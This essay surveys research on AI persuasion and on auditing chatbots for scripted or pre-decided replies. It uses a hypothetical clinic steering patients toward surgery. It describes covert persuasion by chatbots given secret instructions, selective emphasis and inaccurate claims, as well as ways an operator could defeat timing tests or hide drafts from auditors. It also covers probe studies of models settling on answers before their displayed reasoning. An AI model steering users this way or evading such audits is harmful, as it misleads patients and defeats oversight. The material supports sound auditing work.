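Many fears about persuasive AI concern arguments tailored to each person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. In the study, 900 people held short structured debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent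 by 81%, compared with human opponents without them. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could have been due to chance.

The paper originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with the details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. The experiment shows that GPT-4 with personal details beat human debaters, but not whether the details were the reason.

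Larger studies suggest that personalising messages usually adds little to their persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways, including training on participants' own explanations of their views. Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and no method increased it by more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

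Emphasizing facts had a bigger effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, opinions shifted by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when models were simply told to be persuasive. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than that plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, found something similar in real elections. Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland were randomly assigned to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US presidential race, the share of people intending to vote for Harris was 3.1 points higher after talking with a pro-Harris model than after talking with a pro-Trump one. The corresponding effects in Canada and Poland were between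 6 and 10 points. In Canada, talking with a model that favoured Pierre Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points when the model could use facts, and by 2.5 points when it was told to avoid them.

Removing personalisation made no detectable difference to vote choice in Poland. Personalisation did seem to affect turnout intentions among one candidate's supporters, who became more likely to say they would vote after a personalised conversation but not after a generic one. This was one of many comparisons, and the other candidate's supporters did not show the same pattern.

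The models were less accurate when they used more facts. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining every persuasive feature they tested would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation. About 30% of those claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across their conditions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. An operator could therefore require accuracy without giving up much influence.

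These results come from politics, and the paper *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* warns against applying any of the effect sizes to health. Personalisation can also be essential for informing someone even when it adds almost nothing to persuasion. Knowing a voter's age may help a model choose an argument, but if a patient takes blood thinners, the correct answer itself changes.

### Rebuttals that arrive faster than anyone can check them

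Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the hardest comparison, AI systems competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could earn cash bonuses. The AI still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

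The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers restricted it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. Under the restriction, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

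A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Checking 37 claims at one minute each would take 37 minutes, and medical claims would probably take longer. People's sense of whether their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

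Preparation could extend this advantage to systems that would otherwise be slow. A model that reasons for a minute before each answer can't keep up a rapid exchange, but it can use idle time to prepare rebuttals to the objections it expects, such as those ToMAP's persuader lists. If the patient writes, "I'd rather try physiotherapy first," a steering system could immediately send six carefully prepared reasons against it, none of which the patient has had time to consider. An informing system could prepare just as thoroughly but send the two most important reasons, each with a source, along with the best case for physiotherapy.

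Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring for political opinions, which people can revise, but a patient persuaded to have an operation may have had it before the effect fades.

### From agreeing to acting

A clinic that wants bookings cares more about what patients do than what they believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and support the organisations behind them. The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

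Giving people facts about the issue was the best strategy for increasing support for a petition but the worst for getting people to sign it, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not supported the cause, while the effects on action were concentrated among those who already did. Signing a petition is far easier than agreeing to surgery, but if the pattern holds, the patients most exposed to steering are those who already half want the operation. A system could get such a patient to sign without changing any of their beliefs, for example by helping them choose a date.

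These were paid conversations about a set topic, and persuasion in ordinary use looks much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom were given a general chatbot with secret instructions. It argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw the policy mentioned, and those with more persuasive conversations were no more persuaded. Although the instructions called for restraint, the stealth group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

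A clinic's chatbot doesn't face the main obstacle here, because every patient comes to talk about the operation. A smaller experiment in the same study is a closer comparison. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to give either a favourable view or a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect was well below that of an openly persuasive conversation but about five times that of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. This suggests an undisclosed slant can shift opinions when the topic is fixed.

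### Suggested questions

The stealth experiment also shows how an interface can influence what people ask. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and put "conversation starters" about money and the economy on the home page, though users could still talk about anything they liked. Within three weeks, the share who had seen a mention rose to 60%. At the earlier pace this would have taken 11 more weeks.

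A suggested question works the same way at the level of a single message, and it can make the system's own prediction come true. Let p be the chance that a patient would have asked a question unprompted, and s the share of patients who tap it only because the button is there. The prediction then appears to be right in

s + (1 − s) × p

of cases. With p at 10% and s at 30%, apparent accuracy is 37%, although the system understands patients no better than before. If its developers then train it on these logs, it will learn that patients really do want to know what the button offers. A patient who taps "When can I walk normally again?" may never get round to typing the question about blood thinners.

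The operator's goal in selecting the buttons matters. Chen and colleagues, who developed the OnePred predictor, note that query suggestion in conversational systems typically aims to get clicks rather than to follow the user's own line of thought. A rule that maximises clicks favours questions that are easy and pleasant to ask, so it would probably never offer "Could I be worse off after this operation?"

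Suggested questions can also inform patients, often better than a prepared answer can. Many patients don't know that their medication matters, so no forecast of their questions would include it. A button reading "Does my medication change the risks?" shows the most useful question to someone who wouldn't have thought to ask it. The operator would have to choose suggestions by how much the answer could change the patient's decision, even if few people tap them.

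### Foresight in teaching and medicine

Good teachers and doctors choose what to say by predicting how it will affect someone's beliefs. A mathematics teacher knows that many pupils will add a half and a third and get two fifths, and prepares a question that exposes the mistake, such as whether two fifths is more than the half they started with. A doctor knows that "the test was positive" sounds like good news to some people, and chooses other words. The teacher even has a target belief in mind, that the answer is five sixths.

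Whether the steering formula is objectionable therefore depends on T. If T is "the patient can correctly explain the main options and their risks", a system that maximises V is doing what a good teacher does. Looking two steps ahead makes it better at this, because a patient can easily misunderstand a reply that is accurate word for word. The formula becomes objectionable when T is a choice that belongs to the patient.

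But banning targets that involve a choice would go too far. A patient might ask the system to talk them into doing their exercises every morning, and it should be free to try. A better test is whether the person would endorse the system's rule for selecting replies if the operator showed it to them. Few pupils would object to a system choosing the example most likely to show them why their answer is wrong, and the patient who wants help with exercises has asked for the rule. Hardly anyone would accept a system choosing the reply after which patients like them most often book the operation.

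The operator could evade the test by describing the rule vaguely. Its staff might sincerely describe a system that maximises bookings as one that chooses "the replies that patients find most helpful". The description therefore has to name the quantity that the system maximises and the personal information it uses. The operator also can't settle the question by predicting that patients would approve, because predicting consent isn't the same as getting it. If there is real doubt, the operator should show patients the rule and ask.

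A harder objection is that people sometimes reject rules that would serve them well. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory would probably not endorse a system that selects replies to weaken that belief, even if every reply were accurate. The test counts against such a system, but this seems acceptable because the system can still present the evidence when the person asks. It can do so under a rule such as "I give you the best evidence on both sides", which most people would endorse without knowing which conclusion the evidence will support.

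However, disclosure alone is weak protection. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but it still shifted their views, according to Nature Asia (2025). Suspicion helps somewhat. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot changed fewer minds when people saw it as politically biased. Endorsement requires more than a notice, because the patient must be able to refuse the rule and still get answers.

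### What the law and developers forbid

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and has applied since February 2025. Its ban on manipulation has several conditions, and a system breaks it only by meeting all of them:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
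- The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where this distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

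The clinic's soothing reply could meet these conditions if it hid the bleeding risk and the patient then bled badly after an operation they would otherwise have refused. The clinic couldn't defend itself by saying it never meant to distort anyone's decision, because an effect is enough. The case would still be hard to prove, since a regulator would have to show what the patient would otherwise have decided, and every sentence the patient read was true. The Act's preamble also leaves room for lawful medical practice that follows professional standards. Because the Act requires significant harm, it leaves out much steering that people would never endorse, including most attempts to shift opinions on issues like basic income.

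Developers' rules go further in some respects. Anthropic's constitution limits Claude to legitimate means of influence, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is close to the endorsement test. Businesses can restrict what Claude talks about, but they can't have it use tactics such as false urgency to manipulate users against their interests.

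OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its models from steering users to pursue the models' own agenda, whether through manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. However, a model should generally follow a business's instructions to steer users, within limits that rule out manipulating political views. These rules could therefore allow an instruction to favour surgery, although other provisions, such as those on honesty, would still apply.

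An operator can also steer users by choosing among replies that a model has already written. Suppose Claude or GPT drafts 20 replies to the question about blood thinners, all honest and within the model's rules, and the clinic's software sends whichever one its records associate with the most bookings. The steering happens in the clinic's ranking code, so a regulator would have to look there for the selection rule, and the clinic would have to show that rule to its patients.

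## How to test for scripted replies and their effects

A regulator can read a clinic's ranking code, but a patient or journalist who suspects that its AI gives scripted replies can only send messages and study the replies. A script can be a stored answer, or a conclusion that the clinic chose in advance and the system rewords each time. Anyone can vary the messages and time the replies, but comparing drafts with live replies, reading logs or inspecting the model's internal state requires the operator's cooperation.

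### Changing one detail

The most direct way to test responsiveness is to change what the patient says and see whether the reply changes appropriately. The tester writes pairs of messages and sends each message in a fresh conversation. In a decisive pair, the messages differ by one fact that changes the right answer, as in "What are the risks?" and "What are the risks for someone on blood thinners?" In a neutral pair, only the wording differs, as in "What are the risks?" and "What could go wrong?"

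The tester should write down what each reply must contain before sending anything, because a scorer may relax the standard after reading a fluent answer. Tang, Salimi and colleagues (2026) fixed the scoring rules for every item in *IHBench*, a test of voice systems, before any model had replied.

Suppose a tester sends 100 pairs of each kind to three systems, with these invented results:

| System | Decisive pairs where the reply changed correctly | Neutral pairs where the reply changed | Difference |
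|---|---|---|---|
| Careful live model | 82 | 9 | 73 |
| Stored answers, loosely matched | 35 | 3 | 32 |
| Erratic live model | 95 | 60 | 35 |

A reply counts as changed only if its substance differs, for example if it lists different risks, because a live model rarely uses the same words twice. The tester should publish both the decisive and neutral counts, since the difference between them is zero both for a system with stored answers that never changes its reply and for an erratic one that changes it just as often for no reason. With 100 pairs, a count of 82 is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 88%.

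Some decisive pairs should give the patient a reason to refuse the operation, such as a parent who died of bleeding after surgery. If the system acknowledges the death in 19 of 20 such pairs but recommends surgery in all 20, it is adapting the details of its reply to the patient but not its conclusion. The tester has to score the recommendation separately to notice this.

How often a model's output changes means little until someone has marked which changes matter. When Bian and colleagues replaced a second of real sound with silence, the speech models they tested usually gave the same output. That may have been correct, since a model that is listening should mostly keep listening.

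The test can't show when the system wrote its replies. A system that stored separate answers for blood thinners, diabetes and every other condition on the tester's list would pass, as Block's imaginary machine would. An operator who knows the list can prepare answers for it, so the tester should keep the pairs secret and replace them regularly.

### Comparing prepared and live replies

An operator that can switch preparation off can have the system answer the same messages with and without it. If the model always picks its most probable token, an exact check should make the prepared and live replies identical, apart from differences caused by rounding. If the model picks tokens at random, weighted by probability, even two live replies to the same message will differ. The operator then has to collect many replies of each kind and compare how often they mention bleeding, how often they recommend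 surgery, how long they are, and how raters score them without knowing which kind they are reading.

Smaller faults take more replies to detect. In the earlier invented example, live replies named infection first 50% of the time, and a lenience of 5 raised this to 70%. With 100 replies of each kind, a standard statistical test would detect that difference about five times in six. Leaving out the remainder step raised the rate only to 60%, and the operator would need almost 400 replies of each kind for a four-in-five chance of detecting that change.

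Prepared and live replies may still differ even when a test finds no significant difference. If 90 of 100 prepared replies and 90 of 100 live ones mention bleeding, preparation could still have lowered the true rate by eight percentage points. The operator should decide beforehand how large a difference it would tolerate, then collect enough replies to rule out a larger one. With 1,000 replies of each kind, the margin of error on the difference falls below three points.

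Mai and Liang compared replies with drafted openings against replies from the slower model alone. On synthetic conversations, 90% of replies with drafted openings had their first words ready within 81 milliseconds, compared with 1,006 milliseconds for the slower model. The small drop in average quality could hide a few very bad replies, so their main measure was the share of replies that a language model scored 3 or lower out of 5. Agreement between this model and three human raters was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good, but small differences could still go unnoticed.

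The result can depend on which messages are tested. If the system correctly guessed 95 of 100 test messages, prepared and live replies would look equivalent overall even if it handled the other five badly. A clinic should therefore include many near misses, such as the question about blood thinners, and report them separately. Like an exact check, the comparison can't detect anything that affects both kinds of reply, so the live version should run without the system's stored predictions about the patient.

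### What timing can reveal

A system that starts reasoning when a question arrives should usually take longer to answer hard questions than easy ones. A tester can choose easy and hard questions with answers of similar length, send them in random order, and measure how closely the delay follows the difficulty.

Tests should measure the time to the first informative sentence, because a system can start talking before it has anything to say. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, tested voice systems that carry out spoken requests, and timed the first word, the first use of a tool and the answer separately. One system, Ultravox, started speaking after 3.9 seconds on average but didn't use a tool until 6.0 seconds or give the answer until 8.4. It opened 88% of its replies with filler such as "Let me check on that."

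A fast reply is better evidence of how the system produced its answer than a slow one. If a detailed answer to an unusual question arrives in 0.3 seconds, either the system did the work earlier or it did very little. A slow reply could come from live reasoning, a busy server or a deliberate pause.

Security researchers have shown that timing can reveal correct guesses in speculative decoding. The system can send several drafted tokens together when the check accepts them, but it sends only one token when the check rejects the first draft token. The pattern of large and small bursts therefore depends on the text. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) found that an eavesdropper who sees only the sizes of encrypted packets can often tell which of 50 known prompts a user has sent. With little randomness in the model's output, this worked more than 75% of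 the time for all four drafting methods they tested, compared with 2% by chance. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes a related leak in systems where several users share stored answers. A fast reply can reveal that someone else has already asked something similar.

These leaks concern guesses about the next few tokens, or other people's earlier questions, so they don't directly show that a system predicted this patient's message. They also put patients' privacy at risk. Wei and colleagues propose hiding the pattern by padding packets with extra data and sending tokens in larger groups. The clinic should do this, although it removes some of the evidence an outside tester could use.

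An operator that wants to mislead can defeat the timing test by adding delay. It could hold every stored answer for nine seconds, or have a small model rate the difficulty of each question and set the pause to match. The delay would then track difficulty even though the reply was already written. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that replies were composed live, though failing it can still expose an operator that didn't disguise its timing.

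### Records made before the question

Logs are better evidence of when the work happened. For each reply, the system can record when it started and finished every draft, which question it had guessed, when the patient's message arrived, and which tokens it kept after checking the draft. An auditor can then work out what share of the reply predates the question, which is 40% if 60 of its 150 tokens come from an earlier draft. The auditor also needs to see which tokens those are, because a general opening about surgery is harmless but a recommendation written before the question may not be.

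Logs can also show different causes for mistakes that look the same in a transcript. In one recording that Lin and colleagues used, a speaker asks for flights to Rome, then changes the destination to Milan. Two systems searched for Rome. Gemini Live 3.1 started its search 2.27 seconds before the speaker had finished. The other system transcribes speech before passing it to a language model. It waited until 1.79 seconds after the speaker had finished, but its transcription step had already settled on the earlier words. Delaying the search would address the first fault but not the second, which calls for a transcription step that can revise itself.

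Cryptographic hashes make it possible to detect whether an operator has rewritten its logs. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and even a tiny change gives a different one. While the patient types, the system sends a hash of each finished draft to an outside auditor, who records the time. When the operator later hands over the drafts, the auditor hashes them and compares the results. A match shows that the draft existed, word for word, by the time the auditor received the original hash. The system should add random characters to each draft before hashing it, because an auditor could otherwise work out a short draft by hashing guesses.

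This proves that a draft existed, but not that it was the only one. An operator could leave out drafts it wants to hide, or send thousands of hashes and later reveal only the drafts that suit it. Numbering the hashes and requiring the operator to reveal every draft from randomly chosen conversations would make selective disclosure harder, though the operator could still keep unregistered drafts.

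Keeping these records also preserves wrong guesses about patients that would otherwise be deleted. The clinic could fully log only a small random sample of conversations with patients who have agreed to it.

### Looking inside the model

To detect an answer before the model writes it, researchers need access to the model's internals. A model represents each token it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as the answer the model will eventually give. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple one for yes-or-no questions. The researchers record the activations just before the written reasoning begins, average them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtract:

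w = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"

They then score new questions by how closely the activations point in the direction of w. If the scores separate questions later answered yes from those later answered no, the activations already contained information about the answer.

The best-known evidence of planning comes from poetry. In 2025, Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which ends with that word. They had expected it to write word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They then inserted activity for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the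 inserted word in 70% of cases, according to their paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread. These interventions are stronger evidence than a probe because they show that the activity affects the words, while a probe shows only that the information is present.

Later work suggests that this kind of planning depends on the model's size. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes at the line break stand out more in larger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that altering the planned rhyme changed the ending in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but the plan had little effect on the words before the ending. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that interventions at the line break did not affect the rhyme in small open models.

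Ordinary replies are partly predictable too. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from the prompt, before the model began its reply. The probes did better than chance at predicting the reply's length, the animal that would appear in a story, the answer the model would choose after explaining itself, and whether that answer would be right. For the animal and for correctness, accuracy was high at the start of the reply, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. These results could mean that the model forms a rough plan and fills it in as it writes. A simpler explanation is that some prompts make certain replies likely and the probes detect features of the prompt.

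The newest studies test whether a model has settled on an answer while its displayed reasoning still appears undecided. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, with two other methods: cutting the reasoning off partway to force an answer, and having a second model judge whether the reasoning so far had reached one. On questions that mostly test recall, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the second model could tell. On graduate-level science questions, the methods started near chance and improved at similar rates, so the written reasoning seems to have helped the models reach their answers.

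Decisions to act can also form early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict whether a model would use a tool before it wrote any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the other decision changed the model's action in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. But *Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes predicted the decision no better than the text alone did. By the end, they scored 0.976 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

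Part of the disagreement may come from what the probes detect. Just before a model names an option, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name, and researchers using a probe can mistake that information for a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this at points where a model was about to mention an option that it would later reject. In logic puzzles, their probe identified the option about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In a test with a different model, a different probe and general-knowledge questions, the eventual answer was easier to identify than the option about to appear, and Han and colleagues could not determine which difference was responsible. A probe's success or failure therefore doesn't prove whether the model has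 decided.

All these experiments concern planning after the model has read its prompt. Claude couldn't plan "rabbit" until it had read "grab it". Similarly, if the clinic's model settles on its advice immediately after reading about the blood thinner, the advice can still depend entirely on what the patient wrote. To look for a conclusion reached before the question, a researcher would have to probe the model before the patient's message arrives. If the probe predicted the recommendation, and messages that should change the recommendation didn't, that would be good evidence of a fixed position. This test would require deep access to the model, and it would miss a stored answer that the clinic's server sends without running the model.

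### Interrupting a voice system

People often correct themselves mid-sentence when speaking, which gives testers a natural way to change a detail late. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 has 100 recordings of 12 people making requests to imitation services such as a flight-booking site. The speaker corrects something in 21 scenarios. A system passes only if it uses exactly the right tools with all the right details.

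| System | Passed when the speaker made a correction | Used a tool before the speaker finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 58.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 47.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| Ultravox | 35.3% | 23.2% |
| Grok | 29.4% | 41.6% |
| Separate transcription, language model and speech | 17.6% | not given |

Among the five systems with both figures, the one that acted early least often was best at handling corrections, and the one that acted early most often was worst. Five systems are too few to establish a cause, and with about 20 recordings, a single success changes a score by five or six points. But the search for flights to Rome shows how acting early can lead a system to mishandle a correction.

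Developers can train a model not to use details that the speaker has corrected. In *Duopra*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded a voice model for completing requests promptly. It earned 0.1 points for acting in time and lost 0.6 each time it used an outdated detail. This stage of training raised its pass rate across the whole benchmark from 26.0% to 47.7%. The training also rewarded several other skills, so the penalty explains only part of the gain.

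A patient may also interrupt the system's reply, for example by saying "I'm on blood thinners" halfway through the list of risks. In *EchoChain*, Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) interrupted four commercial voice models with new facts like this in 200 conversations. The models passed between 16.5% and 48.5% of the time. Some acknowledged the new fact aloud and then ignored it. For example, one model acknowledged that the user was avoiding caffeine but still recommended a drink that contained it.

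Modi and colleagues took 48 of the conversations and gave the models the same information after they had finished speaking, to separate the effect of the interruption from the difficulty of the task. Failures fell from 92 to 55. The true effect is probably smaller, because the benchmark includes only conversations in which at least one model had already failed, and some of those failures would have disappeared on a second attempt even with the interruption. This selection also makes the pass rates look worse than they would be in everyday use.

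A fair test also needs interruptions that should change nothing. In IHBench, a listener sometimes just says "mm-hm", and the system should continue its sentence from where it stopped. OpenAI's audio models did so in 7% to 31% of cases, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models in 62% to 68%. Failures included starting over and jumping to another stage of the task. These failures are the spoken equivalent of a reply that changes in a neutral pair.

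Stopping when interrupted is much easier than adapting a reply. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) scored the two separately, using newer models. All four commercial systems fell silent every time a user interrupted them. They then resumed with an adapted reply in 68% to 78% of cases, calculated by multiplying each system's rate of resuming by its rate of adapting once it had resumed. The models did far worse when they had to adapt without stopping. When a listener's reaction called for a shorter explanation, the ten models tested usually kept talking, as they should, but on average they shortened the explanation only 4.5% of the time. A language model judged whether the replies had adapted, and nearly half of the benchmark's test items were synthetic.

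Interruption tests measure how well a system can abandon or repair what it was saying, but not whether it composed those words a second earlier or a month earlier.

### A proposed trial

None of these tests measures how scripted replies affect the people who receive them, but a randomised trial could. A proposed design follows.

The trial would recruit adults who are considering an elective knee operation and who have something in their medical history that changes the usual advice, such as a blood thinner. Each would discuss the operation with the clinic's system for 20 minutes. Software would randomly assign them to one of three versions:

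- **Live:** the system starts work only after receiving each message.
- **Checked:** it prepares drafts while the person types, and checks them with the settings the clinic would really use, including any lenience.
- **Stored:** it sends the closest answer from an approved collection, and writes live only when nothing is close.

All three versions should appear after the same delay and at the same speed, because the way text arrives affects how people judge it. Afterwards, a surgeon would go through the facts with every participant before anyone made a real decision.

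| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Participants explain the main options and their own particular risk in their own words, and raters who don't know the group score the explanations |
| Attitude change | Participants rate their inclination towards surgery from 0 to 100 before the chat, after it and three weeks later |
| Refusals | The share who would decline or postpone the operation after the chat, and the share who change that answer after seeing the surgeon |
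| Trust after disclosure | A random half learn how the system produced its replies, and everyone then rates their trust in it |

The number of patients who change their minds once the surgeon has explained the risk of bleeding is a better measure of harm than the number who refuse. A version that left out bleeding might produce very few refusals and then many changes of mind, so fewer refusals would not count as a success. Telling only half of each group how the replies were made separates the effect of the disclosure from the effect of asking about trust again.

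The main outcome should be whether participants can explain their own risk. If 80% can do this after live replies and 70% after stored ones, the trial would need about 300 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Showing that checked replies are as good as live ones, by ruling out a gap of more than five points with the same chance of success, would take about 1,100 people in each group. A clinic could save most of that expense by using an exact check and showing with the equivalence test that the replies don't change.

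The researchers should also record whether each stored answer fitted the question. If stored answers did badly only when they didn't fit, the problem would be in how they were matched to questions. If they did badly even when they fitted, the problem would be storage itself, which would be evidence against the argument that timing is irrelevant.

No published study seems to come close to the whole design. The nearest match is the French comparison site, which randomly chose between stored and new answers but had no checked drafts and didn't measure understanding. The Chinese trial with knee patients had the right setting but didn't compare prepared replies with live ones. Some of the persuasion experiments measured attitude change weeks later, but none varied when the AI prepared its words.
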